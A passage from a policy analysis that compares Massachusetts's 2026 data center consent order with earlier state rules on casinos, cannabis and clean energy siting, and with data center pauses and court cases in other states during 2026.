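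The worst abuse occurred in Fall River, where Mayor Jasiel Correia controlled the host agreements and the letters of non-opposition that some license applicants needed. Federal agents arrested him in September 2019, and prosecutors accused him of demanding bribes of up to $250,000 from cannabis companies in return for his signature. In 2021, a jury convicted him of extorting the companies, among other crimes, and a judge sentenced him to six years in prison.

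In August 2022 Governor Charlie Baker signed a law that tightened the system:

- The Cannabis Control Commission reviews every host agreement.
- Impact fees must reflect a community's actual costs. The 3 percent ceiling remains, but a community can't simply charge that percentage automatically.
- Communities can't charge an impact fee after a business's eighth year of operation.
- Host agreements can't require other payments, including charitable donations.

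The cannabis industry grew large despite the requirement for local consent. Recreational shops had more than $1.6 billion in sales in 2024. Like casinos, the shops opened in communities that allowed them.

### What the cannabis reform means for data centers

Healey's order already has one of these protections, since a state office has to check each community benefits agreement. By contrast, the state did little to oversee cannabis agreements for five years. The review might not reveal a mayor's demand for a private payment, but it could catch public terms unrelated to the project.

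The 2022 cannabis law limits payments to the costs a cannabis business imposes and bans extra gifts. The state's data center standards take the opposite approach and call for benefits in addition to mitigation. That may be reasonable for a project with a much larger effect on its neighbors, but it makes a fair request harder to tell from an improper one, because the developer can't ask to see a bill for the town's costs.

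A coalition's signature could be even harder to police. The federal charge prosecutors used against Correia, extortion under color of official right, generally applies to public officials. It would not cover the leader of a private coalition who took a secret payment to sign, although other laws might. The Environmental Justice Office could lower the risk by requiring a coalition to disclose its members, funding and any payments from the developer.

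The difference in size also limits the comparison. A city may sign agreements with a dozen cannabis shops and learn from each one, while most towns will negotiate over a large data center only once, with far more money at stake. A cannabis shop also has to be in Massachusetts to serve customers there legally, while many data centers can serve them from another state.

### Clean energy: the state takes the last word

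In November 2024 Healey herself signed the law that limited local consent the most. It removed a town's power to block a large solar farm, battery or power line by refusing a local permit. House and Senate negotiators had agreed in October on the bill, which the Massachusetts Senate (2024) titled "promoting a clean energy grid, advancing equity and protecting ratepayers".

Under the law, the Siting Board reviews solar and wind farms of at least 25 megawatts and batteries of at least 100 megawatt-hours. The board has 15 months to decide on a single permit that replaces the separate state and local ones. Cities and towns review smaller projects, and they must also combine their approvals and decide within 12 months. If the board or a municipality misses its deadline, the project counts as approved, with standard conditions.

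Local officials can still take part in the Siting Board's case, and the law created funding to help communities do so. A developer must show how it engaged the people nearby. Under the March 2026 standards, a benefits agreement is optional. But the board can approve a large project even if the town says no.

Healey's administration gave two main reasons. First, Massachusetts law requires deep cuts in emissions, which means building far more clean power and grid equipment as cars and heating switch to electricity. Second, developers had to get many permits one after another under the old process, each open to its own appeal, so a needed project could take years. A commission that Healey appointed in 2023 recommended combining the permits and setting deadlines.

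The state's highest court has also limited local resistance to solar power. It ruled that a zoning board had wrongly rejected a large solar project in a town that is 97 percent forested. The court found that concern about cutting trees was not enough, because rejecting projects for that reason would effectively prohibit them there. The board had to give reasons specific to the site. The court relied on an older zoning law that protects solar energy, so the ruling doesn't help data centers.

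Consolidated permitting began only in 2026, so it is too early to say how many projects the Siting Board will approve over a town's objection.

The contrast with the order is partly explained by how much less the state would lose if towns refused data centers than if they refused solar farms. Massachusetts could not meet its climate targets if every town turned down solar farms. Universal refusal of data centers would lose the state some jobs and tax revenue, but many of its firms could still use servers elsewhere.

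The two policies can also conflict. A data center that relied on solar power would need panels with several times its own capacity. Its host community could negotiate over the data center and collect the benefits, while other towns had to accept solar farms they could not veto. Residents of those towns might fairly ask why local consent counts for the data center but not for the solar farms that supply it.

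### How the order compares

| Rule | Who has to agree | If the community refuses | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste, 1980 | A local committee, whose vote directs the chief executive to sign | Arbitrators can impose an agreement | Statute | About six proposals, no new plants |
| Casinos, 2011 | Local officials, then voters | The project ends | Statute | Four of seven resort votes failed in 2013; two resorts and a slots parlor opened |
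| Cannabis, 2017 | The city or town | The business can't open there | Statute | More than $1.6 billion in recreational sales in 2024; one mayor in prison |
| Clean energy, 2024 | No one locally, for large projects | The Siting Board can approve the project anyway | Statute | Too early to tell |
| Data centers, 2026 | "Key stakeholders" | State agencies withhold permits, if no acceptable agreement exists | Executive order | Too early to tell |

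Each of the three earlier laws that required an agreement specified who had to make it. The order doesn't, which is its most avoidable weakness. The Massachusetts Municipal Association reads the order as requiring a deal with the host community, and the state could have written that requirement as simply as it did in the cannabis law. Naming only the mayor would carry the risk seen in Fall River. The casino law is a better model for the largest projects because officials negotiate the agreement and voters decide whether to approve it.

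The order does not provide for arbitration or give any board the power to approve a project without an agreement. In this respect it resembles the casino law more than the hazardous waste law. But if the Environmental Justice Office accepted a coalition's agreement after a council had refused to sign, the effect would be much like overriding the council. A casino developer had no similar way around a refusal, because a lost referendum was final for that proposal.

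All four earlier rules rest on statute, but the data center rule rests on an executive order, which a future governor could end with a signature. When casino opponents tried to repeal the 2011 law in November 2014, they had to persuade voters across the state, and they lost, according to The Westfield News' *Voters opt to keep casino gambling*.

A statute also determines whether state or local rules prevail when they conflict. Warren's by-laws were invalid because the Legislature had already decided that towns could not exclude hazardous waste plants. Legislators could also bar towns from excluding data centers, and a town would have little basis for claiming that the constitution protected its veto.

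## Limits set by other states in 2026

A company that dislikes Healey's terms can build its data center in another state, but many other states were considering limits too. By the summer of 2026, legislators had filed more than 300 bills on data centers, according to Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center*. Four states show how much approaches to limiting data centers can vary.

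| State | Action in 2026 | Size covered | Who decides on a project | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | Bill to pause permits, vetoed in April | Above 20 MW | Towns and state agencies, as before | Would have lasted until November 2027 |
| New York | Executive order, July 14 | 50 MW or more | The state environmental regulator, once a study is finished | Until the study is finished, perhaps a year |
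| Pennsylvania | Governor's conditions on energy supply, August | No threshold reported | The governor set the conditions | No end date reported |
| Oregon | Governor's letter to the environmental regulator, October 9 | New and expanded data centers; no threshold reported | The regulator, once the pause ends | Until July 2027 |
| Massachusetts | Executive order, September 8 | Above 25 MW | Key stakeholders agree to terms, and a state office reviews them | No end date |

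### Maine: a pause the governor vetoed

Maine nearly became the first state with a moratorium on data centers. Its legislature passed a bill to freeze permits for those larger than 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. The Real Deal's *Maine governor quashes data center moratorium* (2026) reports that her fellow Democrats in the legislature had supported the bill almost unanimously.

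Mills was thinking of Jay, a town in her home county, where a developer planned a $550 million project expected to create 1,000 jobs. The freeze would have stopped that project even if everyone in Jay wanted it. Under a rule like Healey's, the developer could have signed an agreement and gone ahead.

The veto left Maine's towns to decide for themselves, using their own zoning powers. A town that wanted a pause had to adopt one.

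### New York: a pause for a study

New York's legislature passed a moratorium on June 4, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The bill would stop the state from issuing certain permits for large data centers for a year. Governor Kathy Hochul did not say whether she would sign it. On July 14 she issued Executive Order 62, which imposed a narrower pause.

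Hochul's order requires the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to put discretionary permits, which require officials to use judgment, on hold for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. The hold covers expansions as well as new sites, and it applies to any application that was not complete by July 14. Like Healey, Hochul exempted facilities used mainly for research, education or medical care.

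The pause ends when another agency, the Department of Public Service, finishes a statewide study of how data centers affect energy, water, air quality, noise and disadvantaged communities. Brown (2026), in *New York governor orders first statewide data center moratorium*, reported that the pause would last up to a year, which is Hochul's estimate. The order itself has no fixed deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The department does have dates for related work on grid connections, including a white paper due by February 12, 2027.

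New York had more reason to hurry than Massachusetts. By May 2026, companies had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to New York's grid, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). That is about 13 times the demand of the Kraft Group's proposed campus in Sutton.

The order does not affect local permits. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a large data center might therefore proceed if it needs no discretionary approval from the environmental regulator. Healey's order has the same gap because it also works by withholding state permits.

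New York communities may have less bargaining power than those in Massachusetts once the pause ends. Hochul told the state's economic development agency to write a Community Investment Framework to help localities negotiate benefits, but her order does not make permits conditional on an agreement. The legislature's bill would require certain large data centers to pay for programs in their host communities. It defines a large data center as one with peak demand of at least 20 megawatts, so it would cover a 30-megawatt project that Hochul's order does not.

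The bill had not yet reached Hochul's desk when supporters rallied for it on December 2, according to Dalban (2026) in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*.

Hochul's order raises some of the same legal questions as Healey's, including how far a governor can go without a statute or formal rulemaking. Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* described lawsuits as likely, although nobody had sued when the firm wrote it. Hochul probably has the easier case, at least for the first year, because she can argue that the regulator needs the study to judge a project's environmental effects. That argument will weaken if the study drags on. Healey's order, by contrast, can block a permit over a contract that may have little to do with air or water.

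### Pennsylvania: conditions on energy supply

The conditions Governor Josh Shapiro ordered in August require developers to supply their own electricity, and "an increasingly significant portion" must come from clean sources such as solar, advanced nuclear and battery storage, according to Ryan and Chediak. They mention no requirement for local consent.

The difference from Massachusetts matters most for a company that wants to build a gas plant. Gas could supply much of a data center's power at first in Pennsylvania, while in Massachusetts the company would owe the clean energy fee on that power. But a Massachusetts data center can also take all its power from the grid and pay the fee.

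Shapiro's approach should therefore do more to keep other customers' prices down, while Healey's does more to discourage new gas plants. A developer that brings its own power could be worse for neighbors than one that uses the grid if its power plant is next to their homes.

### Oregon: permits on hold, with no local exception

Oregon Governor Tina Kotek began in July by canceling the sale of about 32 acres of state land in Salem to a data center developer. On September 8, the day Healey signed her order, Kotek told every state agency to stop work on requests to buy, lease or cross state land for data centers. The pause lasts through July 1, 2027, unless the governor or legislature replaces it, according to the Oregon Governor's Office's *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*.

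A state has wide freedom to decide whether to sell its land, so this step was legally safer than refusing permits. It also affected fewer projects, because many data centers need no state land.

Kotek took a broader step on October 9, when she wrote to Leah Feldon, the director of the Oregon Department of Environmental Quality, and told the department to stop approving air and water pollution permits for data centers until the following July. The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (2026) describes the letter as effectively a statewide moratorium.

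Of the four actions, Oregon's is the most like Healey's. Both governors acted without a new statute and relied on environmental permits that most large data centers need. But a developer in Oregon cannot lift the pause by gaining the host community's support.

Oregon communities disagree about data centers. On July 27, Hillsboro, a center of the state's technology industry, became the first Oregon city to pause new land-use applications for data centers, with a 120-day moratorium (OPB, 2026). In eastern Oregon, Morrow and Umatilla counties have more than 50 data centers, and Amazon was pursuing another near Boardman. In September, local officials there doubted that Kotek's policies would slow the growth, according to OPB's *Kotek’s push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon* (2026). They spoke before the October letter, which treats Boardman and Hillsboro alike.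 A system like Healey's would let each city decide whether to accept a data center.

### Local consent or a statewide pause

A company that wants to build a 60-megawatt data center with diesel backup in a willing town can negotiate an agreement and seek permits now in Massachusetts, but has to wait in New York and Oregon regardless of the town's position.

If a town opposes data centers but its zoning allows them by right, a pause protects it more reliably while it lasts. Once the pause ends, developers can again build there by right unless the town or the state has changed the rules.

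Groton, Connecticut, paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those above 12,500 square feet. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* cites Groton as a model and recommends that local pauses last at least 180 days, which is longer than Hillsboro's pause.

The institute also makes the main argument for acting statewide, which is that developers who meet resistance can move to a neighboring place with weaker rules. It cites a data center project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line, where it still affected the same people's air and water. Healey's statewide conditions prevent only part of this problem, since a developer can still look for the town that will accept the least in return.

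A statewide pause has the same weakness, because developers can build across the state border. A 100-megawatt data center that moved from Massachusetts to southern New Hampshire would still buy power in the New England market and could still raise prices in Massachusetts. Massachusetts ratepayers would also lose any payments it might have made into their fund.

Healey answered calls for a moratorium by saying the state needed rules in place, but agencies were still writing some of them in early December. A one-year moratorium starting with the order would have ended in September 2027, well before the first Sutton buildings are due to open in 2029. It might have delayed the project, but it would have given the state and the town time to settle their terms first.

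A temporary pause can also work alongside rules for data centers. New York's bill combines a one-year pause with permanent duties for developers. In Massachusetts, Senator Moore's failed moratorium proposals could have given the state time to prepare for a rule like Healey's.

Bargaining risks rewarding individual residents instead of benefiting the whole community. Reinvent Albany's *Recommendations for ESD’s Community Investment Framework for Governor’s Data Center Moratorium* (2026) urges New York to favor investments that serve a whole community over "goodies to buy off individual residents." The government watchdog's advice applies equally to Massachusetts, where residents are among the stakeholders who might sign an agreement. But it should not rule out every payment to individuals, because a guarantee of nearby home values goes to the people who live with the noise.

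### What the industry says

Companies object most strongly to pauses. Amazon warned that Oregon's pause could put thousands of jobs at risk (McNamara, 2026, *Amazon Says Thousands of Oregon Jobs Are on the Line*), and there were also warnings about billions of dollars in planned investment. Business groups made a similar case against New York's pause (Hughes and Chayes, 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*).

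Amazon has an obvious interest in the outcome, but Oregon does have a lot of construction to lose. Massachusetts has much less, so a pause there would eliminate fewer jobs and stop fewer projects.

Thompson Hine warns that projects postponed by a pause could crowd New York's queue for grid connections when permitting resumes.

CenterState CEO, a New York business group, asked for an approach closer to Healey's. Its *NY Doesn't Need a Moratorium to Say No to Data Centers* argues for a framework that is "explicit, enforceable and sets clear expectations" instead of a prohibition. It cites the state's Green Chips program, which holds companies to environmental and community investment standards.

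The unfinished Massachusetts rules fall short by that test. A company in New York at least knows that it has to wait, while one in Massachusetts could negotiate for a year and still not know whose consent it needs.

Companies' threat to build elsewhere is also less convincing than it was. On August 3, Texas, long one of the friendliest states to data centers, announced a pause while it audits new projects. Its governor, Greg Abbott, is a Republican, so companies cannot assume that only Democratic states will restrict them.

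### How courts treated local moratoriums

Developers challenged several local moratoriums in court in 2026. The results depended on what the developer had already done, how it framed its claim and what evidence the local government had.

**Chatham County, North Carolina,** adopted a one-year data center moratorium in February, after ECO TIP West proposed a 750-megawatt cryptocurrency mining project on land zoned for heavy industry. The company sued. It argued that it had invested $11 million and had "vested rights", a legal right to finish a project under the rules in force when the project began, according to North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026). Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban* reports that a state judge exempted the company. The exemption suggests that the judge gave considerable weight to the company's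 earlier work on the project.

In Tennessee, a federal judge dismissed a developer's suit over a data center moratorium, partly because the company had been inconsistent about the kind of property interest it claimed, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the developer can correct the complaint and refile. The ruling favors the local government but does little to settle whether its moratorium was lawful.

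**Imperial County, California.** In September a court struck down the county's freeze on new data centers. The county had adopted it as an emergency measure, which required evidence of a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare, and the court found too little evidence of one. Dodd (2026) reported in *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze* that the county had begun drafting a replacement. The disputed data center still needs an environmental review before it can proceed.

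The Imperial County decision should worry Massachusetts towns least, because their moratoriums need a planning purpose, not an emergency.

Chatham County's loss is more relevant because it shows the danger of acting after a developer has started. In Massachusetts, though, a developer's protection comes mainly from permits and filed plans, not from money spent.

A lawsuit can also pressure a local government before any ruling. In May a developer sued Hill County, Texas, and three of its officials over a one-year moratorium. The developer said it had spent more than $1 million on the project and that the county could face over $100 million in liability, according to Lakelander's *Developer sues over data center moratorium* (2026). A small town might back down from a claim of that size even if it had a good defense.

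These cases all concern local governments, so they do not settle whether a governor can withhold state permits.

### Federal action on state and local limits

When Kotek paused the use of state land for data centers, she contrasted her policy with President Trump's. Willamette Week's *Kotek Pauses All Consideration of State Land for Data Centers* (2026) reported that she said Trump was "telling communities to get out of the way of data center development".

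Two of Trump's 2025 executive orders favor the industry without canceling state or local limits on data centers. In July he told federal agencies to speed up their own permits for large data centers and to offer federal land for them. In December he called for legislation to override many state AI laws but exempted state rules on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

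The federal Clean Air Act limits how long a state can delay some permits, giving regulators one year to decide on a complete application for a major new source of pollution. That limit could allow Oregon's pause of about nine months but not an indefinite refusal to decide. The deadline would not help most developers who need only backup generators, since even the 27 engines in Lowell fall below the threshold for a major source.

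Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt data center construction nationwide until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. The AI Now Institute recommends that any such law explicitly let states and towns set stricter rules. Without that protection, Congress could override a Massachusetts statute on data centers as easily as Healey's order.
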